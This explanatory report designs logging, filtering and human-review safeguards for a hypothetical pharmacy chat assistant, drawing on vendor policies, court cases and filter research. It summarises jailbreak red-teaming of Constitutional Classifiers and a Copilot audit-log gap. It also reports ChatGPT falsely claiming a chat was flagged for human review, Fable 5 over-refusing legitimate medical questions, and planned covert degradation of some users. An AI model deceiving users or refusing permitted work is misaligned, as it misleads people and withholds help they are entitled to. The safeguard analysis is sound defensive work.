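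### How much to record

Storage is rarely the main obstacle. If a full record takes 10 kilobytes, again an invented figure, a month of the pharmacy's traffic comes to about 300 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap disk. That disk would hold 30 million exchanges, many about people's illnesses, which is the harder problem. A thief could copy in an afternoon what the account in R5 needs months to collect.

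Keeping only a sample would reduce that danger, and a sample is good enough for estimating how often the assistant makes a common mistake. But it is nearly useless for R5, which needs a record of every lookup. Suppose an account asks five questions about each of twelve people, and the pharmacy keeps a random 1 percent of requests. The chance that the log holds at least one question about any given person is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9 percent. The chance that it holds questions about six or more of the twelve, enough to trigger the alert, is about one in 100,000. If the pharmacy instead kept every request from a random 1 percent of accounts, it would have a one in a hundred chance of recording the whole pattern.

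That record can be limited to metadata, however, which is data about a request rather than its content. The query uses only the account, the owner of the record and the time. The pharmacy could keep these three fields for a year to find slow thieves and delete the text of the requests much sooner. Old alerts would then be harder to confirm, because the pharmacy could no longer check what an account had asked months earlier.

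Redaction, the removal of personal details from the text, involves a similar trade-off. If software replaces every name with "[name]", nobody can tell whether ten questions concerned one person or ten. A better method replaces each customer's number with a code calculated from the number and a secret key, so the same customer always gets the same code. If the codes were calculated from the numbers alone, anyone with a list of customer numbers could recalculate them and match them to customers. The key has to be stored apart from the log. Even then, a question about a rare disease in a named village may identify the patient, so coded records still need protection.

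### How long to keep it

Logs have to be kept for longer than the pattern takes to develop. If the pharmacy deletes everything after exactly 30 days, the first lookups disappear just as a 30-day query should include them, and an investigator who opens the alert a week later has lost about a quarter of the evidence.

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar basic retention rules but differ more in their exceptions. In *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic promises to remove chats that consumers delete from its storage systems within 30 days. OpenAI has the same limit, according to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* by its chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), and it removes businesses' API requests from its logs after 30 days.

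| Kind of data | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Chat that a consumer deletes | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Content flagged as breaking the rules | Text up to 2 years, classification scores up to 7 years | Longer where legal or security reasons require it, with no fixed period in Lightcap's statement |
| Businesses with a zero-retention agreement | None for most models; 30 days for the most capable, with exceptions | None |

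Anthropic applies the same two-year and seven-year periods to flagged chats from commercial customers. Keeping flagged content longer makes sense because an investigator may need to connect it with something that happens a year later. But false alarms are kept just as long. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the pharmacy's filters flag 1,000 conversations a day and only 100 are harmful. Under a two-year rule, the log would eventually hold about 657,000 harmless conversations, including some from frightened parents who typed "overdose".

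The last row of the table has changed quickly. Under zero data retention, a developer does not store a business customer's prompts or the model's replies after processing them. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days of storage for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, even for businesses with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic still has this rule but now exempts only organisations that it has told they are eligible. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* described a reversal less than three months after the launch, but its headline overstates the change. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

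The EU's AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for high-risk AI systems. These systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that others can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act largely lets providers choose which fields to record, except for remote biometric identification, where it lists several.

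A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A chat assistant that repeats what a leaflet says probably falls outside both groups. If the pharmacy let it calculate doses for individual patients, it might count as a medical device, and the six-month minimum could then apply. But whatever the product, EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires and gives health data extra protection.

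### Who may read it

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology site 404 Media on September 14, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, some in full. Cox based the report on leaked internal documents and prompts he had seen. The contractors rated the replies to help OpenAI improve them, for example by making the chatbot flatter users less. They did not see usernames. OpenAI said it tried to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details could still get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

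Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that they did not think users knew about this. In the same month, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled people about how private their chats are (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). No court has decided whether that is true.

The contractors in Cox's report were improving a product, which is a different purpose from catching misuse. A customer who accepts that a pharmacist may check a dangerous answer hasn't necessarily agreed to let a contractor grade its tone. The pharmacy should therefore grant access by purpose. The security team can see the lookup table but can read the text of a conversation only after an alert. Pharmacists can see the dosing answers they review. An engineer who wants examples for improving the assistant has to request access separately, and the privacy notice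 has to mention this use.

Anthropic describes a strict version of this for the data it keeps under the 30-day rule. By default, no employee can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags it, and every access goes into a second log that the reviewers cannot alter. The second log has the same weakness as the first, since it deters misuse only if somebody other than the reviewers examines it.

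### When a court wants the log

A court can also override a company's retention period. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to train AI. In 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats and business requests indefinitely, including those users had deleted. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, called this an overreach that conflicted with the company's privacy commitments. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI did not store their data.

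OpenAI's broad duty to preserve chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the two sides. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) explained that OpenAI still had to preserve the data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving outputs from certain agreed accounts. Lightcap said the stored data dated from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it.

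The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats involving the plaintiffs' work. A magistrate judge ordered it to produce the whole sample, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards the court found sufficient: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties may use the material. The judge also noted that users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily, unlike people whose phones are tapped. Chats unrelated to the newspapers also counted as relevant because OpenAI might use them in its defence.

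In March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predate OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, so they may show how the model behaved without it. In July the news outlets asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden and destroyed evidence, including ChatGPT logs. AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) quoted OpenAI's reply that the allegations were "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade the privacy of uninvolved people. OpenAI filed its formal opposition on August 14 (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions, according to Rijo's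 *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

Removing names worked as a compromise in New York because the newspapers wanted to study how the system behaved. It could not settle a second dispute, over the chats of a known person, the shooter in the February 2026 mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Victims, families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California. OpenAI asked the court to keep the chat logs sealed, but Judge Jaqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate", partly because the media had already published many of the exchanges. She set the release for December 8, with narrow redactions, and withheld the conversations about weapons and explosives.

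OpenAI's privacy arguments failed for lack of support. It cited British Columbia's privacy law, but nobody from the province had claimed a privacy interest, and the provincial government opposed the seal. OpenAI also didn't show that the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of people's electronic messages, covers ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that in Canada, OpenAI has asked a court to review the provincial privacy commissioner's order to hand over documents.

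Both cases mean that the pharmacy has to add "unless the law requires us to keep it" to "we delete after 45 days", and that its lawyers need a way to preserve selected records without stopping all deletion. They also show the harm in deleting too much. If a customer in R4 died and the log was gone, neither the family nor the pharmacy could find out what the assistant had told the customer.

### Learning from chats without reading them

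Many questions about a product concern groups of customers and can be answered without anyone reading individual conversations. Anthropic described one method, Clio, in December 2024. A language model extracts features such as the topic from each conversation, and software groups similar conversations. A model then writes a short description of each group, with instructions to leave out personal details. The system discards groups that are too small, and a final automated check looks for any remaining private information. Analysts then read the descriptions. The pharmacy could learn this way that questions about crushing tablets had doubled in a week.

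Such a system relies on models to detect private information, and they can miss some. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee for published figures. Software adds random noise to a figure, so that any result is at most e^ε times as likely with one customer's data in the log as without it. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy but needs more noise. Suppose the pharmacy wants to publish how many customers asked about a medicine yesterday, and counts each customer once. With ε = 0.5, the noise would change the count by about two customers on average, which hardly matters if the true number is 4,000. But the guarantee weakens as more figures are published. After 30 daily figures, the bound for a customer who asked every day is ε = 15. The published figures could then be more than three million times as likely with that customer's data as without it, which is almost no protection.

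Neither method suits R5, because the pharmacy has to find a single account, and Clio's minimum group size and the added noise are both designed to hide what any one account did.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is an attempt to monitor individual customers without reading their text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes automated systems that look for misuse across related interactions and send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, without the prompts or replies. The data stays on the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI was testing this with early customers in August 2026. The design limits who can see a conversation, but it makes false alarms harder for OpenAI to recognise because its staff cannot simply read the chat.

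### A log that fails silently

A broken log is harder to notice than a broken filter, which tends to produce complaints from customers it has wrongly refused or from people who have seen something harmful. In 2025 a security researcher found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's documents, could summarise a file without the audit log showing that it had read the file. This happened when a user asked for the summary without a link to the source. Microsoft has since fixed the fault. Until then, an employee could have used Copilot to read trade secrets before leaving with them, and an investigator who trusted the log would have cleared that employee.

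The pharmacy can check for missing records by comparing the number of answers its assistant gave with the number of records in the log. If the assistant gave 1,000,000 answers and the log has 998,700 records, 1,300 are missing. But this comparison would not detect a record with an empty field for retrieved sources, which would be enough to defeat the R5 query. To detect empty fields, the pharmacy needs a seeded test, in which a scripted account asks about fictitious customers in several ways every day and a program checks that each lookup appears in the log with the right owner. The test should include requests that tell the assistant to leave out its sources.

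## Blocking: filters on requests and outputs, and where to set the threshold

Logging an answer that explains how to misuse a cough medicine (R2) cannot undo its harm, so a filter has to block the answer before it reaches the user. The pharmacy's filter checks a million answers a day. Because almost all of them are harmless, even a filter that is rarely wrong will block many more harmless answers than harmful ones.

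### Five kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a list of words and patterns. It costs almost nothing, adds no delay customers would notice, and anyone can read it to find out why it blocked something. It works well for text with a fixed form, such as a card number, but badly for R2, because many harmless questions contain the word "overdose" and many requests for misuse instructions contain no suspicious word.

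A trained classifier is a model, usually smaller than the assistant's, that has learned from labelled examples to give each text a score. The company blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Most of the work is collecting enough examples, though a company can also generate them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained on synthetic conversations, which Claude wrote from a list of allowed and forbidden content. The list allowed recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A classifier usually adds only a short delay, but its errors can be hard to explain. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" had caused Anthropic's filters to switch the writer from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question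 got a normal answer.

A language model can also compare a text with a written policy, such as the "cannot contain" list for R2. The pharmacy can then change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model. In October 2025 OpenAI released two sizes of such a model, gpt-oss-safeguard, for anyone to download. OpenAI recommends them for subtle subjects, for companies with too few examples to train a classifier, and for uses where a good explanation matters more than speed. The models reason in writing before they give a verdict, which takes time and computing power. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that this reasoning can also refer to rules that are not in the policy.

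A probe reuses calculations that the assistant's model makes anyway. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model produces a long list of internal numbers. The probe's score is σ(w·x + b), where x is that list, w is a list of weights learned in training, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even a small language model as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion. The paper's probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is a drawback for a pharmacy. The pharmacy rents its model and has no access to the internal numbers, so only its vendor could install a probe.

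Finally, the model may refuse a request because its developer trained it to. This requires no extra software and adds no delay, but the pharmacy cannot set the threshold, and a vendor's update may suddenly change it. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found that they refused between 0.26 and 40.70 percent of harmless requests. One model refused to create a website with "debatable content". A model's refusal rate on harmless requests was almost unrelated to how often it complied with harmful ones (correlation −0.03), so the pharmacy can't assume that a model that often refuses is safe.

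### Request, finished answer or stream

A filter on the request is the cheapest to run, because a blocked request never reaches the expensive model. Fable 5's filters worked this way at launch, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But the request often isn't enough to predict what the answer will contain. "What happens if I take this with alcohol?" could lead to a warning or to instructions for misuse. Google pairs input checks with only one risk, prompt injection, and output checks with four.

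A filter on the finished answer can assess all of it, but the customer has to wait. If an answer takes eight seconds to write, the screen stays empty for eight seconds plus the time for the check.

With streaming, the customer reads the answer as the model writes it, so the filter checks a few words at a time and has to judge the answer before it is complete. Cunningham and colleagues had to deal with this when training their probe, because each example had one label for the whole conversation. A harmful conversation and a harmless one can begin with the same sentences, so a probe trained to flag every word of the harmful one would also flag harmless openings. The team therefore gave the most weight in training to the places where the probe scored harm as most likely, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not stop an answer.

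OpenAI sometimes gives the user an answer while its slower check is still running, and intervenes if the check finds a problem. For R2, this would detect a problem rather than block it. The pharmacy can hold each answer until the filter has checked all of it, because its answers are short.

### Why most blocked answers are harmless

A filter's catch rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful cases that it detects. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

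As before, 100 of the pharmacy's million daily answers would contain misuse instructions. Suppose it has improved its filter since it wrote the register, so that the catch rate is now 95 percent instead of 90. The table compares two possible false positive rates, again with invented figures:

| | False positive rate 0.5% | False positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers stopped | 95 | 95 |
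| Harmful answers missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless answers blocked | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| Precision | 95 / 5,095 ≈ 2% | 95 / 595 ≈ 16% |

Here, one in 10,000 answers is harmful, a share known as the base rate. At that rate, a filter that catches 95 percent of harmful answers and has a false positive rate of 0.5 percent still blocks mostly harmless ones. They make up 98 of every 100 blocked answers because there are so many more harmless answers than harmful ones to begin with.

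Precision therefore depends on the traffic as well as the filter. If harmful answers rose to 1,000 a day, the filter with the 0.5 percent rate would also reach 16 percent precision, with no change to the filter itself. Because most blocked customers have done nothing wrong, a single block is poor grounds for suspending an account.

### Setting the threshold

To cut wrong blocks from 5,000 to 500 and still stop the same 95 answers, the pharmacy needs a better filter. With the filter it has, it can only move the cut-off, which trades misses against wrong blocks. Suppose the better filter performs like this at three cut-offs:

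| Block answers that score above | Harmful answers missed per day | Harmless answers blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 500 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 5,000 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.95 to 0.80 stops 15 more harmful answers but blocks 400 more harmless ones, or about 27 for each harmful answer stopped. Lowering it again to 0.50 stops only four more harmful answers and blocks another 4,500 harmless ones, or 1,125 for each. The pharmacy should therefore choose 0.50 only if it considers missing one harmful answer worse than blocking 1,125 harmless ones, and 0.95 only if it considers a miss less bad than blocking about 27. Otherwise, 0.80 is the best of the three.

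If the scores were true probabilities, a formula could replace the table. Let p be the probability that an answer is harmful, M the cost of a miss and B the cost of a wrong block. Letting the answer through costs pM on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)B, so the pharmacy should block when

p > B / (B + M).

If letting a harmful answer through is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the pharmacy should block any answer with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful. But filter scores are seldom true probabilities, especially if harmful texts were much more common in the training examples than in real traffic. In the table, only 16 percent of answers scoring above 0.80 are harmful, so the pharmacy has to count the errors at each cut-off.

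It also has to decide how bad a wrong block is. Most wrong blocks are an annoyance, but some are dangerous. Suppose that one in 1,000 wrongly blocked customers is a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets, and that blocking this parent is as bad as giving somebody misuse instructions. Lowering the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.50 would block 4.5 more of these parents a day to stop four more harmful answers. The change would do more harm than good even if the other wrong blocks were harmless.

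*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research paper on Anthropic's first classifiers of that name, explains that the team tried many combinations of thresholds for the request and output filters and chose the one with the highest catch rate that kept false positives under fixed limits. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives in longer conversations, and the limit for single questions was 5 percent. Anthropic did not explicitly decide how much weight to give errors, but the limits still imply a weight. At the pharmacy, 5 percent would allow almost 50,000 wrong blocks a day.

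Anthropic accepted far more wrong blocks for Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic. As a "safety margin", the filter also blocked questions that were very likely harmless. Anthropic passed blocked questions to a less capable model, which reduced the harm from wrong blocks and makes a strict threshold easier to justify.

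### What recent filters achieve

Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 synthetic prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The filters cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, blocking about 95 percent of the attacks that the model alone would have let through. They increased computing costs by 23.7 percent. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

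Attackers who could keep trying did better than tests with fixed prompts suggest. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. The filters held for five days, and then four people got answers to all eight test questions. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question.

The successor is a cascade in which a probe checks every conversation and a classifier assesses only those the probe flags, taking the request and the answer together. The probe's threshold can be low because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if one attack got detailed answers to more than five of the test questions.

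| Design tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real queries refused per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design: separate request and output classifiers | 100 | 19 | 730 |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 150 | 9 | 380 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 9 | 360 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 500 |

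The final system clearly saves computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1 percent to the computation needed to run the model. The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the design in the third row, they would have found 1.7 on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. Expert attackers outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third-row design, though with substantial effort.

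The refusal figure for the final system comes from a month of real traffic beginning on December 1, 2025. The system scored queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results, and flagged 0.05 percent of them. Anthropic calls this an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent, but the drop from the earlier design in the table is only about a third. The 0.05 percent includes any harmful queries that the system flagged.

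The pharmacy couldn't expect to match the 0.05 percent rate even if it had the same system. Few people who use a general chatbot ask anything close to weapons chemistry, while nearly every question to the pharmacy is about drugs. A filter for drug misuse would have to separate harmful from harmless answers on the same subject, so it would probably make more mistakes.

Results for policy-based filters are harder to apply to a product. In OpenAI's internal test, a model had to judge each text under several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger of the two gpt-oss-safeguard models got 46.3 percent of texts right, compared with 43.2 percent for GPT-5, a much larger model, and 52.2 percent for OpenAI's own internal filter. Accuracy on individual policies can be much higher than these scores. If there were five policies and errors were independent,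 a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each policy would get all five right for about 47 percent of texts. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

On two public sets of labelled texts, the larger model had F1 scores of 82.9 and 79.3 percent. F1 combines precision (P) and catch rate (C) in the formula 2PC / (P + C). An F1 score from a test set is a poor guide to performance on real traffic because precision depends on the base rate. The pharmacy's filter with the 0.5 percent false positive rate would have an F1 score of 97 percent on a test set where half the texts are harmful, but less than 4 percent on the pharmacy's real traffic. A buyer needs the catch rate and the false positive rate separately, and OpenAI's report does not include them.

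The report also does not test filtering in different languages. It does show that the larger model, at its highest reasoning setting, answered 85.3 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly in Spanish and 60.2 percent in Yoruba. A model that understands Yoruba less well will probably misjudge more Yoruba texts, but the scores do not show whether it would miss more harmful answers or block more harmless ones.

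A single overall rate can hide both problems. If 90 of the pharmacy's 100 harmful answers are in English and the filter stops 88 of them, it needs to stop only seven of the other ten to reach 95 percent. If 50,000 of the million answers are in Polish and the filter wrongly blocks 3 percent of those, Polish speakers get 5 percent of the answers but about 30 percent of the wrong blocks (1,500 of 5,000). The pharmacy should therefore calculate both rates for each language its customers use.

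### The objection that filters suppress health information

Critics of blocking argue that it restricts legitimate speech and keeps health information from people who need it. The most detailed measurements are in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues tested Fable 5 on eight sets of medical questions before Anthropic relaxed its biology filter. They recorded refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 refused 17.4 percent of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. On the four text-only sets, two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4 percent.

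All three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 exam questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, so the refused questions were not especially hard. Most refusals concerned basic science, such as how a drug acts on the body. Fable 5 also refused 99.4 percent of 1,122 rare-disease cases, and rewording the prompt produced answers to fewer than a tenth of those it had refused. The refusals were most consistent for severe metabolic disorders in children. When Fable 5 did answer, it was at least as accurate as the other models on nearly every set, so the filter was blocking good answers.

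Exam questions contain more basic science than patients' questions do, so these rates do not show how often ordinary users were refused. But Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quoted Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

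Anthropic replies that it would otherwise have had to hold the model back for weeks or months, including from people who had no questions about biology. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it had rewritten the filter's rules with expert advice and retrained the filter. In its tests, the new version sent about 85 percent fewer biology questions to the weaker model. Anthropic still blocks professional questions on subjects such as virology and toxicology. It also checked that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful content, but it didn't publish how much harmful content either version catches, so outsiders can't tell whether the new one misses more.

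This defence depends on the size of the possible disaster, so it doesn't apply to the pharmacy. Misusing cough medicine can kill the person who takes it, but refusing to tell a parent how much paracetamol is dangerous can also lead to a death. The pharmacy also gains little by blocking facts printed on the leaflet in every packet. Its filter should block instructions for getting high but allow discussion of overdoses.

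### What to offer besides refusal

When a filter blocks an answer, the assistant can still offer the customer something in its place. The policy files of Baracaldo and colleagues include options such as an explicit refusal, a polite redirection and an informative answer with a disclaimer. For R2, the assistant could give a partial answer, limited to what the pharmacy's policy file allows, or a safer answer to a related question, such as how to get help with cravings. It should show the poison helpline number whenever the filter blocks an answer, because a parent in an emergency can't wait for someone to correct the filter.

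*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) offers a way to measure these replies. Using 1,100 high-risk medical queries, it gives one score for whether a refusal actually withholds the harmful help and includes an appropriate explanation, and another for whether the reply still contains useful, clinically appropriate guidance. A refusal that gives a reason but no guidance can do well on the first score and badly on the second. A polite change of subject may be no better than a bare refusal for the person who asked. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which examined how users and professionals experience refusals in mental health conversations, also counts such redirections as refusals.

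Passing the question to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, gives the customer some answer, but a company that builds on someone else's model should check that this happens. Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically. But Okonkwo and colleagues used the programming interface for outside developers, and they found no sign that another model had answered in any of the 1,945 refusals.

Customers can appeal only if they know about the block. At launch, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less helpful to users who seemed to be developing advanced AI models, without telling them. It abandoned the secrecy within days of protests. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards have to be more robust because people can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It called its choice of hidden safeguards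 "the wrong tradeoff". It also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters.

Appeals take staff time. If one in ten wrongly blocked customers appeals and each case takes three minutes, 5,000 wrong blocks a day create 25 hours of work, and 500 create two and a half. Appeal decisions also give the pharmacy labelled examples for retraining its filter, but only of wrong blocks, because customers don't appeal when the filter lets a harmful answer through.

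A company can also apply different thresholds to different people. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying who is asking, because the harm in an answer can depend on who reads it. Anthropic already exempts some users from its weapons filters after checking their organisation, their compliance with its policies and their information security. The pharmacy could let nurses and doctors register with their licence numbers and see more detailed answers about toxic doses. But most of its customers, including the parent of the toddler who found the tablets, have no licence to show, so the pharmacy still needs to give good answers to unverified users.

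## Human review: what people can catch and how many cases they can handle

A filter can't determine whether a dose is right for a particular child, so the main control for R1 is review by a pharmacist. But the pharmacy has many more dosing answers than pharmacists to check them, and pharmacists also miss errors.

### Four arrangements

"Human review" can mean approval before sending, review of flagged cases, random sampling after the fact, or appeals.

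With approval before sending, the arrangement that R1 needs, a person reads the draft while the customer waits.

In flagged-case review, software picks out conversations and a person decides what to do about them. This suits R4 and R5, where a quick decision can still get help to a customer or suspend an account. Since most flags are false alarms, reviewers spend much of their time on innocent customers. They also see only what the software looks for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigations team once looked for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

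Random sampling happens too late to stop an answer, but it gives every answer the same chance of selection, so the pharmacy can estimate how often a mistake happens and find mistakes that nobody thought to flag. For R3, a sample could show how often the assistant writes as if it were a pharmacist. The contractors in Cox's report also read chats afterwards, and they train ChatGPT not to present itself as a person.

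In an appeal, a customer asks a person to reconsider a decision. Appeals work well for wrong blocks under R2 and wrong suspensions under R5, such as when a carer who orders for a whole nursing home is suspended. They do little for R1, because a customer who gets a wrong dose usually has no reason to doubt it.

Customers can't see which of these arrangements is in place. Fortune (2025) described a user named Brooks who realised that ChatGPT had been encouraging his delusions. The chatbot falsely told him that the conversation had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the false promises when he analysed the chats. The pharmacy should test whether its assistant ever promises a pharmacist's check that won't happen, since a father who expects that check has less reason to read the leaflet.

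### How many wrong doses nine pharmacists can stop

Suppose that 20,000 of the million daily answers state a dose, and that 200 of those doses are wrong. (All figures for the pharmacy are again invented.) If a pharmacist needs three minutes per answer, checking all 20,000 takes 1,000 hours a day. One pharmacist can check 120 answers in six hours, so the pharmacy would need 167 pharmacists reviewing every day.

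Software could instead rank the answers by how doubtful they are and send only the top 1,000 to pharmacists. An answer might rank high because the customer didn't give the child's weight, because the medicine comes in several strengths, or because the model gives a different dose when asked again. Checking 1,000 answers takes 50 hours of work, which nine pharmacists can finish in six hours. If those answers contain 180 of the 200 errors and the pharmacists catch 85 percent of the errors they see, they stop 153 wrong doses. The other 47 still reach customers, 20 because the software didn't send them for review and 27 because pharmacists approved them.

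The register's first rule was to hold every answer about a child. The table assumes that there are 4,000 such answers, that they contain errors at the same rate as the rest, and that reviewers always catch 85 percent of those errors.

| Answers checked | Hours a day | Pharmacists a day | Wrong doses stopped | Wrong doses that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 | 1,000 | 167 | 170 | 30 |
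| All 4,000 about children | 200 | 34 | 34 | 166 |
| The 1,000 most doubtful | 50 | 9 | 153 | 47 |

Checking everything takes 20 times as much work as checking the 1,000 most doubtful answers and stops only 17 more errors. It might even stop fewer, because people are worse at finding rare things, and a pharmacist meets about one error a day in unsorted answers, compared with about 22 in the ranked ones. If pharmacists caught 75 percent of the errors in unsorted answers, checking everything would stop 150, three fewer than checking the 1,000 most doubtful. The pharmacy should therefore change its rule, although it can still move answers about children up the ranking because an overdose is more dangerous for them.

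This result depends heavily on the ranking. If the top 1,000 contained only 120 of the errors, the same nine pharmacists would stop 102 and let 98 through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2 percent and the other 29.6 percent. Presumably the second system's errors were easier to predict. A company that compares vendors only on accuracy would miss a large difference in staffing costs.

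Three minutes may also be too little. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports a simulation in which clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft. At that speed, 1,000 answers would take 75 hours and 13 pharmacists. Drafts don't reliably save time. In a 16-week Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages for which a draft was available. They started from the draft in 58 percent of cases, but only 227 messages, about a quarter, kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings in hospital pilots, and clinicians had to edit nearly all the drafts before sending them.

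Nine pharmacists have 54 hours for 50 hours of work, which leaves little room for a busy evening. If 100 drafts arrive in an hour when four pharmacists are on duty, they finish 80 and the other 20 wait. The pharmacy has to decide in advance what happens to those 20. If the software releases them after ten minutes, drafts go out unreviewed when demand is highest. The software should instead hold the drafts until a pharmacist reviews them, tell customers about the delay, and give them a number to call if they can't wait.

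### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer may defer to the machine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two ways this can happen: people follow incorrect advice, or they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, an expert's estimate moved from the correct side of a 25 percent threshold to the wrong side after incorrect advice. Correct advice led experts to fix a wrong judgement in 29 others. The 7 percent is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the rate among those with incorrect advice must be higher. Time pressure didn't change how often experts switched to the wrong side, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

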